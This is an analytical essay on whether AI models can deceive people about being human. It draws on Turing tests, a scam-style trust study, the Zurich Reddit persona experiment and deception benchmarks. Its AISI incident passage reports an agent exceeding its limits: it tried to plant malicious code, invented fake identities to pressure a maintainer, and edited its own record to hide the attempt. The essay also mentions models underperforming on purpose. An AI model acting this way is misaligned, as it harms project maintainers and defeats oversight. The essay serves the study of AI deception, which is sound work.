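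Truth-default theory therefore predicts that laboratory tests overstate how often people spot a machine in daily life. But assuming that everyone is human is the more accurate policy when machines are rare, just as believing everyone is when lies are rare. If one online stranger in 20 were a machine, people who judged as Rathi and colleagues' interrogators did would be right about 70% of the time. People who never considered the question would take everyone for human, so they would be right 95% of the time but miss every machine.

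The prediction applies only to what people notice at the time. Levine holds that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies later, through a confession or by checking the facts. A five-minute Turing test allows for neither, so it may understate how many people would eventually find out they had been talking to a machine.

A warning does not always help. Stel and van Dijk (2021) report in *Response* that people who had been made distrustful became worse at judging both truths and lies, partly because they relied on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this because the usual cues are uninformative but don't point the wrong way, so relying on them should lower accuracy to chance but not far below it. He accepts that some people, such as smooth liars and awkward honest people, consistently give the wrong impression, but says they are not typical. GPT-4.5 with its persona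 gave the wrong impression to interrogators who had been warned, and unlike a smooth liar, a model can talk to millions of people at once.

### How often people become suspicious

Spontaneous suspicion of AI seems to be rare but growing. *Are you an AI?* (2026) found that clients of human crisis counsellors suspected an AI in 0.8% of conversations in June 2024 and 2.6% in March 2025. These suspicions were all mistaken, so they are the same kind of error that Rathi and colleagues' interrogators made when they took 29% of real people for machines. The low rate per conversation is compatible with the *RealityTest* survey, in which most people recalled having been unsure at least once.

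Counsellors offered reassurance to 84% of the 1,157 suspicious clients. More than half of the clients who received it then became less suspicious, and another 28% moved on. The reassurances were true, but the clients mostly had only the counsellor's word for it, and a model instructed to deny being an AI could have written the same reassurances.

### A week of messages from a stranger

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends or courts someone for weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that ran without people. The operations still used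 people partly because forced labour was cheaper than automation.

The researchers then tested whether a model could carry out the trust-building stage alone. They told participants that the study was about how relationships form online, and asked them to chat on WhatsApp with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One partner was a person and the other, unknown to participants, was an AI agent based mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners had similar personas and followed a daily agenda adapted from scammers' playbooks, but the conversations stayed platonic. On the fourth day, for example, the agent pretended to be ill to win sympathy.

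The agent had instructions never to reveal that it was an AI. Its software split long replies into short messages, added typos, waited minutes before answering, and restarted the conversation after a long silence. As in the San Diego experiment, the result applies to this whole system rather than to the model alone.

At the end of the week, participants rated how much they trusted each partner. The agent scored higher overall (p = 0.007), particularly on emotional trust (p = 0.004). It also scored higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online communication, but those differences were not significant. Participants also sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

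On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded with 46% of the 22 participants (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value. On a standard exact test for paired results, the difference would be significant only if everyone who installed the human's app had also installed the agent's.

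The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the agent recommended a productivity app it had been talking about since the fifth day. Of the 32 people who began the main study, 10 dropped out, reportedly for lack of time or interest. The trust ratings are therefore better evidence of the agent's advantage than the installations are.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) nevertheless cites the 46% and 18% as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who did the work as part of their regular duties. Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers, who have months of practice and are often under threat, to do better.

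### What participants noticed in hindsight

Some participants briefly doubted that the agent was human, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them convinced themselves that it was. One asked whether the agent was using AI to answer and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a participant's name, its apology for being forgetful was enough to settle any doubt.

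After the week, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI and asked which. Of the 22 participants, 20 chose correctly (a 95% interval of about 72% to 97%). Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret oddities they had explained away. Hindsight bias may explain why the signs seemed so obvious, but it doesn't explain the accuracy, since people with no useful information would have been right about half the time. The participants had evidently noticed differences between the partners without taking them as signs of a machine, as truth-default theory would predict.

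Some participants may also have answered correctly because the message that revealed the deception described the AI as "designed to build trust", which pointed them towards the warmer partner. Even so, the agent had gained more trust than its human rival over a week, although it would have won only two of 22 games in a three-party test.

An ethics board approved the deception. Participants agreed to have their chats recorded and knew that the researchers could not tell them everything beforehand. The researchers screened participants for distress, monitored the messages, explained the deception afterwards and offered to delete their data. Although one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," the researchers report no harm.

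These safeguards made the study less like a real scam. Participants had agreed to talk to both partners, who introduced themselves as part of the study team. A request to install an app is less suspicious from a researcher's colleague than from a stranger, so participants may have been more likely to comply with either partner. The study also left out the first contact, when many targets of real scams stop replying.

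### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The forum's members had not agreed to take part in the experiment. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments, on a forum with 3.8 million members.

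Some of the accounts claimed personal experience that gave their arguments weight. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* describes how the researchers used a second AI to infer users' age, race, gender, location and politics from their earlier posts.

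The researchers measured persuasion by counting "deltas", which the forum's users award to comments that change their minds. By this measure, the AI's comments were three to six times more persuasive than people's, according to Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit*. iAfrica reports that the draft also states that users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments.

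A delta is evidence of persuasion but not necessarily of deception. If an AI persuades a reader with a sound argument, the reader's only false belief may be about who wrote it. The published accounts don't show how many deltas depended on an invented biography. The comparison with human commenters is also inexact, because people choose which posts to answer and don't usually have software that profiles the poster.

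Other researchers can't easily resolve these questions, because the team decided not to publish its results after the moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that the moderators asked the university to block publication, discipline the researchers and apologise, while Reddit prepared legal demands. The university's ethics commission issued the lead researcher a formal warning, but had initially argued that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate because the project gave important insights and the risks were minimal.

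### Was the deception justified?

The main objection is that the researchers experimented on people without their consent. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, and rejected the claim that such manipulation was low-risk. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, thought the experiment had harmed the forum, because members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The moderators said they often help researchers who approach them first.

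The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the experiment unfeasible, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that they had checked every comment for harm. They also pointed out that people come to the forum to hear arguments against their views.

The feasibility argument is partly right, because researchers can't find out whether users would notice an AI if the users have already been told about it. But it doesn't justify the invented rape victim or the profiling, since a comment can make an argument without either. Nor does it explain why the researchers could not have asked the moderators. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving the forum's users. That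 method avoids the harm, but it can't show whether users would have noticed the AI.

### A false identity that nobody asked for

In both of these studies, researchers decided that the model would pose as a person. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a case in which an AI agent invented false identities on its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in which models had to break into a simulated network. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

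In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

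The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected that it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. Both could examine the code as well as the agent's account of itself, which fits Levine's view that people catch lies by checking content against evidence. Nobody has reported whether the maintainer believed that the identities were real people, and he or she may have believed it and still rejected bad code.

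The agent's only instruction was to solve the challenge, so the case is stronger evidence of a propensity to deceive than GPT-4's lie to the hired worker, where the testers gave more help. But the conditions were unusual in some runs, where a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. Similar behaviour also occurred in runs without that fault. AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than part of the test.

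The incident doesn't give a rate of deception either. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, but some of the 19 didn't involve deceiving anyone. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

### What this evidence adds, and what it costs

These cases can answer questions that a Turing test can't, because a Turing test makes people suspicious and gives the model the aim of passing as human. The cases show whether people become suspicious without prompting, whether they do what someone with a false identity asks, and whether a model adopts a false identity unprompted. They also show which defences work in practice. Code review stopped the attack, whereas a Turing test would have measured only whether the maintainer recognised the machine.

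Studies where people were not warned about AI provide weaker evidence about causes. Gressel and colleagues had a human comparison for every participant, but the AISI incident had none and the Reddit comparison was uncontrolled. With so few cases, one unusual prompt or one careful maintainer can determine the result.

Beliefs are also hard to observe when asking about them would alert people to the AI. On Reddit, the only evidence that people didn't notice is the lack of complaints. An earlier experiment with cloned voices, *Hello, It's Me* (2021), shows why that evidence is weak. None of the 14 participants showed suspicion while talking to a fake interviewer, but four said afterwards that something had seemed off. Some had kept quiet out of politeness. One thought the voice was "very obviously" fake but said nothing, having taken part in deception studies before.

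Asking people afterwards whether they noticed an AI may overstate their suspicions. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) recorded people's calls with an AI agent without telling them it was one, then asked how long it had taken them to realise. Some said they had realised within 30 seconds from its voice and appearance. But they could tell from the question that the agent was an AI, so they may have remembered their doubts as stronger or earlier than they were.

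Clare and Levine's method could reduce both problems. Researchers could randomly assign people to a human or a model with the same persona, and have them list their thoughts about their partner before anyone mentioned AI. The researchers would then ask whether the partner was human. Participants could consent beforehand to some concealment, as they did in Gressel and colleagues' study, without learning what was being concealed.

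## Whether passing the test shows an ability to deceive

It would be useful if a Turing test could replace experiments on people who don't suspect an AI, because those experiments are slow and ethically awkward, while the test takes five minutes with willing participants. Jones and Bergen describe the test as "a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people", meaning its ability to make them falsely believe it is a real person. They add that people could use models with this ability for social engineering (tricking someone into giving up information or access) or to spread misinformation. Jones's remark to UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models" is even broader, since a lie can be about anything.

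Getting from a win to the broader claim takes four premises:

1. An interrogator who picks the machine has come to believe that it is human.
2. Causing someone to hold a false belief is deceiving them.
3. The model caused the belief, rather than its prompt or the interrogator's habits.
4. A model that succeeds with this falsehood will also succeed with others.

If the first three are true, the model deceived interrogators about what it was. Any claim about its ability to deceive people in general also requires the fourth to be true.

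### Do interrogators believe their verdicts?

Interrogators in a three-party test have to pick a witness even if they have no idea which is human. In the San Diego interface, they also rated their confidence on a slider that ran from 100% for one witness, through 0% ("total guess"), to 100% for the other. The win rate doesn't include these ratings, so a win at 5% confidence counts as much as a win at 95%, although only the second is good evidence that the interrogator held a false belief.

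Even so, a high win rate implies a minimum number of false beliefs. Suppose the interrogator sincerely believes that the machine is human in a share f of games, sincerely believes the truth in a share c, and guesses in the remaining share g. If guesses are right half the time, then:

win rate = f + g/2

interrogator accuracy = c + g/2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives f − c as the win rate minus the accuracy. Since c can't be negative, f is at least that difference. For GPT-4.5 with its persona, the difference is 73% minus 27%, so between 46% and 73% of games ended in a false belief. For LLaMa with the same persona, the range is 13% to 56%. If a machine wins exactly half its games, the lower bound is zero, so it may not have fooled anyone.

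These minimums would be too high if interrogators with no real opinion tended to choose the witness who used slang. But other evidence suggests that pure guesses were uncommon. Interrogators who felt more confident were more often wrong about GPT-4.5, which would be odd if most of its wins were guesses. In the Finnish experiment, which let judges remain undecided, only three of 36 did so. The first premise is therefore fairly well supported for GPT-4.5 and less so for LLaMa. Jones and Bergen have published their data, so other researchers could recount the wins using only verdicts above a chosen confidence level.

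### Agreeing to be fooled

We don't usually accuse an actor or a poker player of deceiving anyone, and an interrogator has likewise agreed to a game in which one witness pretends. Candussio and colleagues make the permission to pretend explicit in their detective game, where the guilty model is "licensed to deceive". If this permission means that no deception takes place, winning such a game can't show an ability to deceive.

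Bluffing in poker differs from acting because it can create a false belief. A theatre audience never believes that the man on stage is the Prince of Denmark, but a poker player who folds the better hand holds a false belief and loses money because of it. The interrogator is in the same position as the player who folds. Consent explains why the bluffer has done nothing wrong, but it doesn't make bluffing easier. If anything, the bluffer needs more skill, because the other players expect bluffs.

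A more serious difficulty is that something can cause a false belief without having any ability to deceive. ELIZA deceived its interrogators, in the broad sense of the word, in 23% of games, but few people would credit it with an ability to deceive. The philosopher Keith Gunderson made the same point with a thought experiment, retold in *Turing Test*, a 2000 survey by Saygin, Cicekli and Akman. An interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall and tries to tell a man from a woman by the way each steps on it. The experimenters then replace the man with a box that drops a rock on the foot. The interrogator might make as many mistakes as before, but Gunderson denied that the box would be imitating anyone.

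An ability implies some control over the result, and strategic deception provides a test for that control. Jones and Bergen point out that without any prompt a language model would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting to being an AI. With the right instructions, the same model claims to be a person. Its false statements therefore depend on the aim it is given, whereas ELIZA and the rock do the same thing whatever the aim. The second premise holds for the language models in this stricter sense too, regardless of the interrogator's consent.

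### Who is the deceiver?

The San Diego researchers decided that the model should pose as a shy young person who uses slang, so the deception may be theirs rather than the model's. The philosopher Richard Purtill raised this objection in 1971, calling the imitation game "just a battle of wits between the questioner and the programmer" in which the computer was not essential. Saygin and colleagues, who report his argument, find the battle-of-wits description reasonable up to a point but reject the claim that the computer is not essential.

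Purtill's view is clearly right about some machines. NASA's Perseverance rover has a Twitter account that posts in the first person, as if the rover were reporting from Mars. Natale notes in *Artificial intelligence and gullible humans* that some people asked whether this was deception. If it was, NASA's press office, not the rover, was deceiving people.

In their preprint, Jones and Bergen called the objection "a distinction without a difference". They argue that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules a person wrote. They add that developers could train a model to behave like the persona without a prompt, and that nobody would then draw a different conclusion. The published paper keeps these arguments but drops the phrase. It calls the models' failure without the persona "nevertheless significant", because the failure suggests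 that the models can't easily work out for themselves what would seem human. Bergen said much the same to the university's news service.

The reply works if the question is whether the whole system can pass for a person, since a fraud victim is no better off if the prompt contributed to the deception. But the prompt's contribution matters if the question is what the model itself can do. Training the persona into the model would not settle that question, because the developers would still have chosen the behaviour.

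In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford described the ability that a winner would need. They illustrated it with Turing's game between a man and a woman, drawing on a finding that American women use a wider range of colour words than men. A woman who says "crimson" is simply talking as she normally does, but a man who says it to win has to know about the difference, use it deliberately, and be ready to defend himself if his opponent questions him about shades of red. A machine would need the same tactical awareness about everything it said, so whoever built it would have made "an artificial con artist".

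Winning the Turing test would be excellent evidence of an ability to deceive if it required all this. But the researchers did much of the thinking for GPT-4.5 by working out which character would convince people and trying several before settling on one. GPT-4.5 still had to answer questions that nobody had anticipated, and it used the character better than LLaMa did. It therefore deserves credit for the performance, but not for much of the strategy. Newer models may need less help, since GPT-5.2 wrote its own persona for the Finnish experiment when asked.

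### When the judge does the work

The interrogator also contributes to the false belief. Hayes and Ford write that when a machine passes, either it has the quality being tested or the judge wasn't clever enough to ask the right questions. Natale goes further and argues that the technology's real significance is that humans are prone to being deceived, not that machines can be like humans.

This objection is weak on its own, because all deception exploits something in the victim, as a swindler exploits greed. The more important question is whether the model adapts to the interrogator's habits or merely happens to fit them, like the woman who says "crimson" without thinking. A machine can benefit from people's habits without adapting to them. Jakesch and colleagues, for example, made machine-written profiles seem more human just by selecting the ones that matched readers' expectations.

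Jones and Bergen consider whether their models won through "cheap tricks" of this kind, such as grammar that people don't associate with an AI. They reply that tricks alone can't be enough, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. That doesn't follow, because if most interrogators judge by style, a machine with the right style can beat most people, as the profile experiment shows. Jones and Bergen also say that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a direct measure of anything in the model.

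The human witness can also determine the result. Hayes and Ford thought a winning machine would have to persuade the judge that its opponent was the machine. GPT-4.5 couldn't see the judge's conversation with the human witness, so it couldn't influence how that person came across. In an early Loebner Prize contest, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs, so a program competing against her could have won without doing anything clever.

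### A liar against an honest rival

The two witnesses have different tasks. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (French, 2012) describes a computer that tries to fool the interrogator and a person who tries to convince the interrogator of the truth. French's earlier survey, *The Turing Test* (2000), observes that in Turing's original game the man and the machine that replaces him both play "out of character", because neither is a woman. French thinks the modern version is almost certainly harder for the machine.

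Critics usually call it unfair that the test requires a machine to pretend to be human. That objection makes sense if the test is meant to measure intelligence, but a test of deception has to require pretending.

The asymmetry also means that the score has no human standard for deception. Saygin and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is between the machine and the man in Turing's original game, since both are impostors. GPT-4.5's wins show that it was more convincing than honest witnesses, but not whether it is a better deceiver than an ordinary person.

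People can't pretend to be human, so the test can't compare a model's lie with the same lie told by a person. Researchers could instead give people a false identity of similar difficulty, such as a job they have never done, and have the model claim the same job. The model and the human impostors would tell the same lie to the same kind of interrogator, who would try to pick out the person who really does the job.

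### Would the skill carry over?

Gunderson also objected to treating one success as proof of a general ability. In his example, a salesman calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" but can show only that it picks up dust. Gunderson thought success in the imitation game was a similarly narrow basis for calling a machine a thinker. John Stevenson replied in 1976 that a machine that could play the game could do an impressive range of things, so playing it is not one narrow skill.

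The same dispute arises if we replace thinking with deceiving. Stevenson's reply assumes an interrogator who explores that range. French proposed an especially demanding method, in which the interrogator asks many people odd questions before the test, such as how suitable "Flugblogs" would be as a name for a computer company or for air-filled bags used to walk across swamps. The witness whose answers best match the typical human pattern is probably the person. To win, a machine would repeatedly have to guess or lie convincingly about reactions it has never had. The San Diego interrogators mostly made small talk, and their typical five-minute game contained about four replies from each witness. Style can help a witness much more in a conversation like that.

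Many other deceptions require more than style. A caller who pretends to work for a bank's fraud department has to know what the customer can see in her account, avoid claims she can check, explain why his number isn't the bank's, and tell the same story when he rings back the next day. A witness who claims to have had leftover pasta for lunch runs few of these risks, because the interrogator can't check. This may be one reason the undergraduates, who could ask about campus life, were harder to fool than the Prolific workers.

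There is some evidence that a model deceives in a consistent way within one kind of task. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* compared four models on questions of increasing size. OpenAI's o3-mini consistently tended to conceal information, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B and phi-4 consistently tended to fabricate it. Passing as human takes both skills, since a model has to hide how much it knows and invent a life. A fraud may depend mainly on one of these skills, so a single score for passing as human might not predict whether a model would succeed at fraud.

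One of the three cases in RogueAI could help test whether the skill carries over. In the other two, the guilty model only has to lie about what happened. In this one, it plays Omnicron, a villain disguised as the superhero Sentinel, and has to maintain the disguise while lying about a theft. If the models that escaped most often as Omnicron also escaped most often in the other two cases, that would be modest evidence for a common skill. At the festival, the game ran only on GPT-4.1, so researchers would need to repeat it with a range of models.

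### The correlation that would settle it

The most direct test of the fourth premise would be to score many models on an identity test and on other deception tasks, then check whether the same models do well on both. No published study seems to have done this.

Three models appear in both the San Diego experiment and the MASK benchmark, but their results give little evidence about whether passing the test shows an ability to deceive. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won more games than LLaMa, and it also lied more often under pressure in MASK. Without the persona, LLaMa had the highest win rate, followed by GPT-4.5 and then GPT-4o, the reverse of their order by how often they lied. The apparent relationship between winning and lying therefore depends on the prompt, and MASK measures whether models are willing to lie rather than whether their lies succeed.

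*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) reports the right kind of statistic, a correlation across models, but for a different pair of tasks. Models announced a move in a game and then made one. In Matching Pennies, a player can gain by announcing one move and making another, while in the comparison games this brings no advantage. The researchers measured how much more often each model's move contradicted its announcement in Matching Pennies than in a comparison game, and correlated this increase with the model's score on Web of Lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. The correlations were 0.53 (p = 0.030) and 0.55 (p = 0.023), depending on the comparison game, though not every correlation in the study was significant. If the tests were two-sided, these figures imply about 17 models, and the 95% confidence interval for 0.53 would run from roughly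 0.1 to 0.8.

That result links a model's strategic use of falsehood to its reasoning, which the San Diego interrogators seldom tested. It gives some reason to doubt that winning the Turing test predicts this kind of deception, but it isn't a test of that prediction.

*DecepEval* (2026) compares how often AI agents deceive in neutral conditions with how often they do so when something in the task induces them to, and relates these rates to general capability scores. In tasks that involved using software tools, more capable models generally deceived less when induced to. In coding tasks, they tended to deceive slightly more. In long tasks, nearly every model deceived almost all the time, so capability could explain very little. If the relationship with capability can change direction between tasks, a correlation between an identity test and one other task would not be enough to show that the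 test measures an ability to deceive.

A good study would therefore include several deceptions, such as false trivia, a false account of the model's own work, and a story that has to survive a second conversation. Every model would receive the same instruction to deceive, so that the scores reflected skill rather than willingness. The researchers would also need to account for general capability, because better models may simply do better at everything. If I is the identity score, D the score on other deceptions and G general capability, the correlation between I and D after accounting for G is:

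r(I,D given G) = [r(I,D) − r(I,G) × r(D,G)] / √{[1 − r(I,G)²] × [1 − r(D,G)²]}

Suppose identity scores correlate at 0.6 with other deceptions. If general capability correlates at 0.8 with identity scores and 0.7 with the other deceptions, controlling for capability reduces the 0.6 to about 0.09. The Turing test would still predict deception, but an ordinary mathematics or coding benchmark would too.

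| Result | What it would mean for the fourth premise |
|---|---|
| A high correlation that survives accounting for capability | Support: the identity test captures something that other deceptions share |
| A high correlation that disappears | The test predicts deception, but only as a rough measure of general capability |
| A correlation near zero, with reliable scores | The premise fails |
| High for some deceptions and low for others | The premise holds only for particular kinds of falsehood |

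The study would need many models and many games per model. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. The uncertainty would be greater if several models came from one developer. *DecepEval* found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived at similar rates despite different capability scores, so they should not be counted as fully independent. Too few games per model would make the scores noisy and pull the correlation towards zero, which could make a true premise look false.

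Researchers could test a single model by giving it a persona in randomly chosen conversations while it tries to mislead people about trivia. If the persona that helped GPT-4.5 so much in San Diego did not help it mislead people, the persona's benefit would be specific to passing as human. The quiz study that compared Claude with human persuaders gives some reason to expect this result, since people who thought their human persuader was an AI were no less compliant. But the researchers did not control what participants believed about their partner, so only an experiment that assigns personas at random could show the effect.

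### What a failure would show

A model that does badly in the Turing test may still be good at deceiving people. French points out that failing the test proves nothing about intelligence, because many people would fail if they took the computer's role. The same is true of deception. In the quiz study, people nearly always recognised Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an AI, but it misled them more often than the human persuaders did. Anyone who had used an identity test to decide whether Claude was a risk would have been badly wrong.

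A low score can also come from the prompt. A researcher who had tested GPT-4.5 only without the persona might have concluded that it couldn't pass for a person.

Refusals are even less informative, because they can be as easy to overcome as Claude's was in the Paris experiment. A model that always admitted to being an AI would win almost no games because of its rules about identity, but it could still lie persuasively about an investment. A model might even lose on purpose by hiding its ability to imitate people, just as Turing expected a machine to hide its skill at arithmetic in order to seem human.

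The test demands a consistency that ordinary deception often doesn't. Hayes and Ford note that a man who failed to seem feminine in 10% of what he said would almost always lose the game, because the judge is looking for slips. A fraudster who sends a million messages can succeed by fooling only a few recipients.
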